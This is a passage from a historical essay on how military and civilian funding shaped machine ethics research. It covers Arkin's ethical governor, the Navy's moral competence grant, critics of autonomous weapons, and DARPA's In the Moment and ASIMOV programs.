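Four of the six articles mention the military or the Navy. Six is too few to establish a rate, but the texts show how writers associated the research with machines that kill. Payne (2014), *US Navy wants smart robots with morals, ethics*, reposted the Slashdot item, whose writer said that the idea "smacks of SkyNet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and gave the Navy's list of peaceful uses in the same sentence. WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong* reported that the research concerned non-combat tasks such as firefighting, but much of the article was about Arkin's armed robots. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics*, which relied on Tucker, moved from the grant to "Killer robots! Coming soon to a government near you."

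Press coverage accurately called the project "military", since the Navy was paying, but it was misleading to say that the military was going to build anything. The grant paid universities for basic research. GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* (2014) similarly described a project "to field robots", although the team had promised only demonstrations. Tucker also wrote that the United States prohibited fully autonomous lethal robots, but the Pentagon's directive allowed them with senior officials' approval.

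The researchers and their funder had also given journalists reasons to think of war. The universities' news releases described a battlefield robot medic that met a wounded Marine. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's release, Bringsjord defended his approach by saying that no set of rules could anticipate everything "in the world of war". His group was preparing to demonstrate one robot that gave in to a desire for revenge and another that resisted it. Bello told Tucker that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table". Readers of these details could reasonably wonder about weapons even if no journalist mentioned *Terminator*.

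But not all coverage emphasized the military. Electronic Design's *Researchers try to teach robots to be good* named the Office of Naval Research as the funder, though its headline used no military terms and the article also discussed how a self-driving car should choose between two motorcyclists.

### Coverage of the eldercare robot

The Andersons' robot got a gentler reception than the Navy grant. *Scientific American* featured the work in October 2010. Later that year, a UConn Today article headlined "The Ethical Robot" explained how the robot decided when to remind patients about their medicine. The Andersons told UConn Today that they wanted to refute science fiction's portrayal of robots harming people, whereas writers on the Navy grant used science fiction to suggest a danger.

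This comparison is too favorable to the civilian project. UConn Today is the university's own publication and was writing about one of its retired professors, so it was unlikely to be hostile. The robot's job was also harmless, and the project's funding was far smaller than $7.5 million.

Arkin's later work allows a closer comparison because the researcher stayed the same. After he used NSF money to adapt his governor for Parkinson's patients, the headline of a 2017 article was a question about whether a robot might mediate the reader's next doctor's appointment. A version of the software that had given him a reputation as a defender of "killer robots" was now covered as a healthcare curiosity. But the funder and the robot's task had both changed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the money. The Navy grant comes closer because it kept a military funder while emphasizing rescue,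 and most of the headlines still led with the military.

### The charge that the research makes weapons respectable

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that words such as "ethical", "humane" and "guilt" were "linguistic Trojan horses" that bring human qualities into a discussion of programs that have none. In Arkin's adaptor, a value called "guilt" rises with each violation until it passes a limit and the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compared this with a thermostat that turns off the heat at a set temperature. Nobody calls the thermostat ethical, even if the owner of a care home has to install it to keep residents from freezing. He suggested that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name than "guilt".

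Sharkey accepted that Arkin meant well, but he worried that politicians and officers would believe a technical solution to the moral problems was near and therefore resist a ban. He urged scientists to use objective terms with funders, policymakers and the press. He wrote that the idea of the ethical robot soldier appeared "almost weekly in the press", though he gave no count.

Some evidence suggests that the research helped opponents of a ban. Sharkey pointed out that two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had cited Arkin's work as an ambitious effort to build the laws of war into algorithms. He objected that Arkin was not researching how to identify civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He was right about identification, but Arkin's governor included a simple proportionality check, though its figures were invented. Two years later Waxman told the Geneva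 meeting that a ban was unnecessary and inappropriate, and that autonomous weapons might reduce the danger to civilians. The American delegation also took up Arkin's question of how it would affect the ethical judgment if such weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

Other evidence counts against the idea that the Pentagon wanted an ethical robot as cover. The same delegation insisted that machines "do not make decisions" and only match inputs against criteria that people have set, which is close to Sharkey's complaint about language. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, discussed Arkin's work and warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". According to Wareham, no country at the meeting vigorously defended fully autonomous weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their possible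 advantages.

In *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, Fleischman (2015) went further than Sharkey. He called research on the governor immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" for weapons development, and said that engineers had a duty to refuse to help develop the weapons. But studying a safeguard can also show that it is inadequate, and Human Rights Watch used Arkin's published design to do this. It asked roboticists to adopt a code of conduct, not to abandon research on ethical software.

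Arkin answered that the research could reduce civilian casualties. He told The World (2013) that his aim was "not necessarily more efficient killing machines but possibly more humane ones". He had also told HistoryNet that, having helped to create the technology, he bore some responsibility for it and wanted to take control of it early. His support for a moratorium makes this answer somewhat more credible, since someone who only wanted to sell the weapons would be unlikely to ask governments to wait. But a moratorium ends if the technology becomes good enough, and people who think a machine should never decide to kill cannot accept that condition.

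Wendell Wallach and Bello defended the research more broadly, arguing that autonomous machines were coming anyway. Wallach told Tucker that robots at home and in war would face situations their designers had not predicted, so researchers should start finding out how safe they could make them. Bello pointed to self-driving cars, which were already on the roads while researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics. He did not want the military to be in that position when lives were at stake. This is a good argument for research on rescue robots, which almost nobody wants to ban, but a weaker one for research on weapons, which governments can decide not to build. Williams made this point in Geneva, saying that robots might be inevitable but giving them decisions about life and death was not.

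Sharkey also distinguished between the two uses, telling Tucker that scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example but that he would be deeply troubled if the military extended such a system to lethal weapons. The researchers could not promise that the military wouldn't do this. Scheutz told GCN that choosing the robots' ethical rules was up to whoever deployed them, not his team, and that he expected the rules to comply with national and international law.

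Tucker, a journalist, suggested that researchers might calm public anger about armed unmanned vehicles if they could show robots doing "moral math". The critics feared this outcome, but neither the Navy nor the team had stated it as an aim.

### What other AI researchers thought

Press coverage is poor evidence of the field's standing among scientists, and there is little direct evidence. Robohub's *Robot Ethics Part 2*, a page for a robotics podcast, introduced Arkin as a world-renowned expert and one of the pioneers of robot ethics. In Tucker's article, the AI researcher Steven Omohundro welcomed the Navy grant because the military was already creating systems that would have to make moral decisions. Both remarks are friendly, but they come from people who were already interested in the subject.

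Military connections evidently did not make Lin, Arkin, Malle or Scheutz outcasts among other researchers. Civilian reviewers rated Lin's 2009 proposal highly after his work for the Navy, NSF funded Arkin's healthcare project in 2013, and Malle and Scheutz's groups won a conference award in 2015. The dispute over weapons did not divide everyone into camps either. Sharkey thanked Colin Allen, Wallach, Lin and Alan Winfield in his 2012 article for comments on drafts.

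None of this shows what AI researchers outside machine ethics thought of the field. Fleischman said that specialists in computer ethics avoided the subject of lethal robots at a 2013 conference, but that was his impression, and they may have been embarrassed, opposed or uninterested. Arkin's survey had found that most roboticists rejected killing by autonomous robots, but it did not cover whether they thought research on ethical software was worthwhile.

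The clearest statement from AI researchers came in July 2015, when many signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned that such weapons could tarnish the field and provoke a public backlash against AI. In Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, one signatory described the developments that worried the signatories as specific and imminent "despite their lack of filmic qualities". Arms Control Association's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reported that 88 countries had met in Geneva that April and widely agreed that controlling the weapons was important, but not on how to do it. The researchers' letter did not mention machine ethics, and signing it did not rule out working on the Navy's robot medic.

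## How military money affected the field's research questions

Military money could have led machine ethics researchers to questions they would not otherwise have studied, or it could have gone to researchers whose questions already suited an armed service. The terms of the awards and the researchers' work before and after them sometimes show which happened.

### The awards side by side

The table covers American public awards for machine ethics whose size is on record.

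| Payer and years | Sum | Problem | Source of the ethical rules | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2005–2006 | $110,631 | Weighing duties that conflict | Ethicists' verdicts on cases | Right answers in 14 further cases |
| Army, 2006–2009 | $290,000 | Keeping armed robots within the laws of war | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Simulated missions |
| NSF, 2011–2015 | $76,243 | Finding the relevant duties in any field | Ethicists' verdicts on cases | Agreement with five ethicists |
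| NSF, 2013–2019 | $1,537,911 | Protecting the dignity of Parkinson's patients | Clinical literature | Interviews with nine older people |
| Navy, 2014–2019 | $7,500,000 | Giving robots moral competence | People's norms and judgments, and formal principles | Promised demonstrations; in practice, simulations and separate experiments |
| NSF, 2017–2020 | $556,650 | Choosing between harms in a car crash | Ethical theories | Models based on crash records |

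The totals below are minimums because they leave out NSF's award for the eldercare robot and the share of the Navy's money for Cal Poly that went to robot ethics. Neither amount is known.

| Awards counted | Army and Navy | NSF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by 2011 | $290,000 | $186,874 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Begun by 2014 | $7,790,000 | $1,724,785 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Begun by 2014, without the Navy grant | $290,000 | $1,724,785 | 1 to 5.9 |
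| Begun by 2017 | $7,790,000 | $2,281,435 | 3.4 to 1 |

The military's funding lead after 2011 comes entirely from one Navy grant. At $7.5 million, it was 26 times the Army contract and nearly five times NSF's award for the Parkinson's robot. The claim that military money dominated the field therefore depends on this grant, which began nine years after NSF's first award.

The two military projects also had little in common. Arkin took his rules from law, while the Navy team studied how ordinary people assign blame. If military funders had dictated where the rules came from, the projects should have been more alike.

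The tests of success differ more clearly by funder. The Andersons compared their programs' answers with ethicists' verdicts, whereas Arkin demonstrated his governor in a few scenarios. But weak testing was common throughout the field. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems and found that over half the papers had either an informal evaluation or none.

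### Lessons from physics and oceanography

Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether military patronage changes the content of science. Paul Forman made the best-known case in a 1987 article on American physics. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, reviewed its figures in a lecture at MIT. Spending on basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, defense-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons, provided 96 percent of the money for basic academic research in physics. By 1954 they provided 98 percent, even though the country had founded NSF in 1950 as a civilian alternative.

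Forman argued that this money drew physicists away from fundamental questions and toward techniques and devices the military could use. In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe recalls that Forman called the effects "distorting".

Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, gave a more favorable account of the same years. He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but argued that physics flourished under them. Particle physics grew, as did branches that directly served national security, such as quantum electronics. In his view, physics became more diverse and, in many areas, part of the national security system.

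The disagreement over whether military money distorted physics is partly about what physics would have become without the money. Nobody can observe that, but historians can make smaller comparisons. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) follows Marlan Scully, who worked in the fields that supporters of the distortion thesis use as their model case. He and others studied military devices and the foundations of physics at the same time, and his applied and basic research influenced each other. A military purpose can also create a field. Benjamin Wilson argues, according to Physics Today, that nonlinear optics grew out of the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers.

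In *Science on a Mission* (2020), Naomi Oreskes examined how military money affected oceanography's research questions. Her case is closer to machine ethics because the money came from ONR, the office that later paid for the moral competence project. ONR was the only patron of ocean research in the United States for several decades, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology.

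One of Oreskes's examples is *Alvin*, a submersible that scientists used to discover hydrothermal vents, the hot springs on the deep sea floor. She found that the Navy wanted it for purposes such as salvaging sunken submarines, although most accounts say that scientific curiosity led to its construction. She also found that scientists could not use it for basic research until it had spent three years on Navy missions.

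The Navy's needs led to a great discovery, but they also left gaps. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* describes a 1965 proposal to look for giant squid with *Alvin*, when sea life was not a top priority for the Navy. Decades later, oceanographers wanted to measure the ocean's temperature by sending loud sounds through it. Because marine biology had been neglected, they were surprised when people worried about whales and other marine mammals objected. Oreskes calls such gaps "domains of ignorance". This one was convenient for the Navy because it discouraged research on the harm that the Navy's equipment did to underwater life.

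Watkins and Ohnesorge's review *Science on a Mission* sorts the cases in Oreskes's book of the same title into six kinds of influence. Besides affecting which questions scientists pursue, a patron can change how they picture the thing they study and how they later describe their own motives. Oceanographers liked to say they "painted their projects blue", meaning that they invented a military use to get money. Oreskes concluded that they more often painted them white, playing down real military purposes.

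A researcher's statement that the Navy never interfered is therefore weak evidence that its money didn't affect the research questions. Bello's later claim that the moral cognition research responded to a weapons policy may overstate the military's influence, because it looks like an attempt to make the work sound relevant to the Navy.

The comparison with machine ethics has limits. The armed services supplied about 82 percent of the recorded public money for awards begun by 2014, not far below Forman's figures, but without the Navy grant their share falls to 14 percent. Oceanographers needed the Navy's support to get a ship, whereas anyone with a computer can contribute to machine ethics, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out. Secrecy also mattered less in machine ethics. Arkin and the Navy team published their designs, while some oceanographers could not discuss evidence for plate tectonics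 with colleagues because the data were classified.

### What the researchers did before the grants

Selmer Bringsjord's work is the clearest case of an approach that came before the grant. The Andersons' 2005 symposium already included "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic", according to AAAI's list of contents. Its first author was Konstantine Arkoudas, a colleague of Bringsjord's at Rensselaer. As Tolmeijer and colleagues summarize it, the paper argued that well-behaved robots need formal logics of action, obligation and permissibility, and it implemented one in Athena, a theorem-proving system. Bringsjord and Bello were writing about ethical robots by 2006. When the Navy began funding the project eight years later, Rensselaer's part of it again used logic, in a richer form.

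The Navy seems to have selected research that was already under way, but earlier military funding may have influenced that research. The Air Force had also supported Bringsjord's research on ethical robots, so work that predated the Navy grant may still have followed other military funding. His examples had also become military by the time of the Navy grant. In 2012 he and a coauthor proposed a logic for lethal battlefield robots in which a human's instruction has the role that a god's command has in some religious ethics.

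Bertram Malle's case, by contrast, is the best evidence in the record that military money steered research questions. He was an expert on how people blame one another, and his group and Scheutz's published their first comparison of blame for humans and robots in 2015, the year after the grant began. The evidence is not conclusive, because joining a roboticist's team might have turned his attention to robots whoever was paying. But the Navy's call gave Malle and Scheutz a reason to apply together.

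Scheutz himself needed little persuading, because NSF was already funding him to work on machine ethics when the Navy project started.

Arkin is harder to classify. He proposed the ethical governor himself, and after twenty years of work with a heavy military emphasis, he did not need the Army to interest him in armed robots. But those years may explain why he saw lethal force as the problem to solve when he turned to ethics. A comparison that goes back only a few years before a grant will miss this kind of influence, which resembles what Oreskes found among oceanographers who learned to see the ocean in terms of the Navy's problems.

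The Andersons are a useful contrast, because neither their idea nor their choice of medicine came from a funder.

### The same researcher with different payers

When Arkin moved from Army to NSF money, his method changed less than his subject. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify both the military governor and its healthcare version as combinations of rules and optimization that work from sensor data. The setting changed from war to medicine, and the evaluation from example scenarios to a test with people outside the field. By 2019 Arkin was using NSF money to study what a robot should do when ethical theories conflict, a question he had largely avoided in the governor by relying on law.

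NSF and the Navy funded Scheutz at the same time. For NSF he studied how a robot could protect a patient's dignity, and for the Navy he studied how a robot should choose which norm to break, using a scenario with a wounded Marine. Both projects needed a robot that could reason about people.

Patrick Lin, by contrast, continued to study military subjects with civilian money. After the Navy paid for his report on military robots, NSF paid him and his partners to study ethics in cyberwarfare. Wolfe warns that sorting Cold War projects into military and civilian can make the civilian ones look innocent. Lin's NSF grant shows why the funder is a poor guide to a project's subject.

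For Arkin and Scheutz, at least, the setting they studied changed with the funder. But researchers choose where to send their ideas. A roboticist who has one idea about hospitals and another about battlefields will send the first to NSF and the second to the Army, and the resulting record will look much as if the funders had steered the research. Only the rejected and unsent proposals could show whether some of the ideas existed because of the money.

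### Questions that no military call asked

Neither the Army's open call nor the Navy's topic on moral cognition invited research on whether machines that make moral decisions should exist. Bello considered that discussion out of date. The Navy required applicants to describe the benefit to defense, and a researcher who concluded that nobody should build such machines would have had trouble doing so.

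Some military-funded researchers still asked whether robots should be allowed to kill. Arkin's Army-funded survey asked people whether they accepted killing by robots, and he reported that most did not. The Navy-funded Cal Poly report considered a moratorium and rejected it. The funders published or allowed these discussions, so they did not silence the researchers in these cases.

Most respondents to Arkin's survey thought that robots would make wars easier to start, but neither his team nor the Navy project went on to study whether they would. This is the closest parallel to the neglect of marine biology, since in both cases the missing research concerned harm that the funder's own equipment might cause.

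The grantees' expertise may also explain why they did not study whether robots make war more likely. That is a question for political scientists, and both grants went mainly to people who build software or study individual minds. NSF, a civilian agency, did not ask its grantees whether ethical machines should exist either. The clearest case of a funder adding a question to a project already under consideration is NSF's request that the self-driving car team look at cybersecurity.

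The field also continued to discuss the question. The program of the 2005 symposium included "Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View" and "The Ambiguous Ethical Status of Autonomous Robots". Robert Sparrow, Noel Sharkey and Human Rights Watch all argued in print that armies should not use such weapons. A philosopher can make that argument without a ship or a laboratory, so a lack of military interest hindered this work much less than it hindered the study of squid.

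### How much of the field was military

Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey offers a rough count. They assigned only 13 of the 49 papers to a particular domain:

| Domain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 |
| Home care | 2 |
| Cars | 2 |
| Military | 2 |
| Engineering | 1 |
| No particular domain | 36 |

The two military papers are Arkin's 2007 report and a 2016 paper on a system that ranks principles such as military necessity and the protection of civilians. The system used a scenario to set the weight of each principle, and its developers then compared it with the judgments of experts and other people.

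The count is somewhat low. The survey classes Bringsjord's 2012 logic as having no particular domain, although its summary describes the logic as being for lethal military robots. The survey also covers only one paper per author when several describe similar systems, and leaves out experiments on human judgment that did not feed into a working design. Those rules exclude much of what Malle did with the Navy's money.

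A paper's subject is also a poor guide to its funding, which the survey did not record. A broader count would include every paper from a group that ever had military support, for any purpose. Besides Arkin's report, it would include one paper on his laboratory's healthcare governor, three from Bringsjord's circle, one by Malle's group, one on Northwestern's MoralDM, and two that build on Stan Franklin's work, which began with software for the Navy. The total is at least nine of 49 papers, or 18 percent.

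Even that is far below the military's 82 percent share of the recorded money. The two figures are not directly comparable because the survey includes papers from other countries and many that had no large grant. Still, the gap makes it hard to believe that the armed services set the whole field's agenda. Most researchers built general systems and illustrated them with whatever examples they chose.

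The Swiss defense department's science and technology office partly funded the survey itself, but it is hard to see how the money affected the classification.

### The case for steering and the case for selection

The wording of the Navy's call is the first piece of evidence for the view that military money steered research questions, because an official chose the question before any team applied. Topics in that competition attracted about 12 white papers each on average, so perhaps a dozen teams worked out how they would study moral cognition for the Navy. About eleven of them received no grant, and some may have pursued their plans elsewhere. The call could therefore have influenced researchers the Navy didn't fund.

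Ideas from a funded project can also spread to other research. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite Arkin when they discuss law as a standard for testing ethical machines in general, and again when they advise that a narrow domain makes the problem manageable. If other researchers learned from Arkin's Army project to treat law as a substitute for ethics, the contract affected how they saw their subject, even when their own work was peaceful. The Army's money also supported graduate students, who learned the field by studying armed robots.

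The evidence about methods favors selection, since Bringsjord's logic and Malle's theory of blame came before the Navy grant. Bello had been part of the research community for years when he wrote the call, so some of the questions he put to researchers had come from them. Researchers could also easily ignore military advice. The Cal Poly report recommended building robots with virtues, above all a warrior's character, but none of the systems in the 2020 survey relies purely on virtue ethics.

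An agency can seriously influence a field just by selecting what to fund. Without changing anyone's mind, it can make one approach look like the mainstream by funding it on a scale that others cannot match. The Navy grant could have done this for research on human moral psychology, but there was no sign of it in the survey by 2020. Most designers still used top-down rules, and only about a tenth relied purely on learning.

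On this evidence, selection explains the researchers' methods better than steering does, but steering helps explain their examples and settings, and perhaps Malle's turn to robots. The case for steering would be much stronger if several of the losing white papers came from people with no earlier interest in moral machines.

### In the Moment

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, later took up some of the questions that the Navy's call had raised about trust and about cases with no settled answer. DARPA (2022) announced In the Moment, a program on decisions that often have no single right answer, such as emergencies in which two experienced officers may disagree about what to do. The program aims to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a human decision-maker whom people trust.

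Companies do much of the work. DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to identify the attributes that guide human decisions, and it chose Kitware and Parallax to build algorithms that match those attributes. The first setting was battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four of these attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. "Merit focus" is how far a medic favors patients who were not to blame for what happened. "Affiliation focus" is how far the medic favors his or her own unit. The other two concern the medic's safety and whether to keep searching for more casualties or stay with the current ones.

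The experiment begins with a questionnaire that scores a medic on these attributes. The researchers then show the medic decisions by several unnamed decision-makers, some set to match the medic's scores and others not. The medic rates his or her trust in each one and chooses which should take over. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's system, which uses a large language model to score each option on the attributes and a separate statistical step to make the choice.

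In a study of 64 military medical participants, McVay and colleagues found that people trusted a decision-maker more if it decided as they would. The correlation was about .23, so similarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Similarity had a larger effect on delegation. When participants had to choose, those willing to delegate picked a system matched to their own decisions over an unadjusted one 85 percent of the time.

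This measures agreement, which can be a bad reason for trust. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded. A system that copies a medic's preference for his or her own unit could win that medic's trust by breaking the law of war. In the Moment treats that preference as a setting, although Arkin's governor would have treated a rule like the Convention's as a prohibition.

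The program sets the definition of trust, which Matt Turek (2024) of DARPA described as a person's willingness to hand difficult decisions to an algorithm. Kitware says DARPA wants the share of decisions that people delegate to rise from 60 percent in the first phase to 85 percent in the second. To learn when people ought to refuse, an agency would need another measure, such as how often they reject a system that is about to make a serious mistake.

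DARPA had planned to study mass casualties in the second phase. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, that phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, with the aim of letting AI act without a person supervising each decision. It was still under way in January 2026. Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, ran trials with the program's methods in October 2025. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says participants learned only afterward that the "medic" they had judged was an AI. Dstl had not yet published the results when it described the trials in March 2026.

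The program has also involved universities. Kitware counts 60 publications with its academic partners, many more than most earlier machine ethics projects produced.

### ASIMOV

With its other program, DARPA returned openly to weapons. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals in January 2024, and DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. Neither the contract announcement nor the program's page gives the contracts' value, and DARPA's announcements of In the Moment also omit that program's cost, so nobody can use these sources to extend the table of awards.

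ASIMOV's contractors generate simulated military situations of increasing ethical difficulty and try to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically hard a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The program doesn't build weapons or the software to control them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The contractors include Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, which make weapons, and the University of New South Wales, whose project with Arizona State University is called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

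Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the program runs for 24 months in two phases. On that schedule, contracts that began in late 2024 would finish around the end of 2026.

A good benchmark would show how often a system fails in unfamiliar situations, which Arkin's demonstrations could not show for his governor. It could also give a commander a reason not to use a weapon in situations rated too difficult. In that limited sense, ASIMOV comes closer than the earlier calls to addressing when armies should do without such machines.

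But the customer chooses the values. In its *ASIMOV* program, DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the program. A benchmark of that kind could give a high score to a weapon that faithfully carries out a bad order, unless the contractors also score the order. DARPA's advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions can raise this problem but cannot settle it for the contractors.

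DARPA's influence on these projects is easy to see, because the agency set the problems and hired contractors to solve them. The Navy's interest is harder to trace. ONR's *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming* describes a current program that covers theory of mind, social cognition and machines that understand their teammates' intentions, all of which Bello had wanted. It does not list ethics or moral judgment, and it names a different program officer. The Navy's explicit interest in moral machines may have depended on Bello, much as NSF's first awards had depended on Ephraim Glinert.
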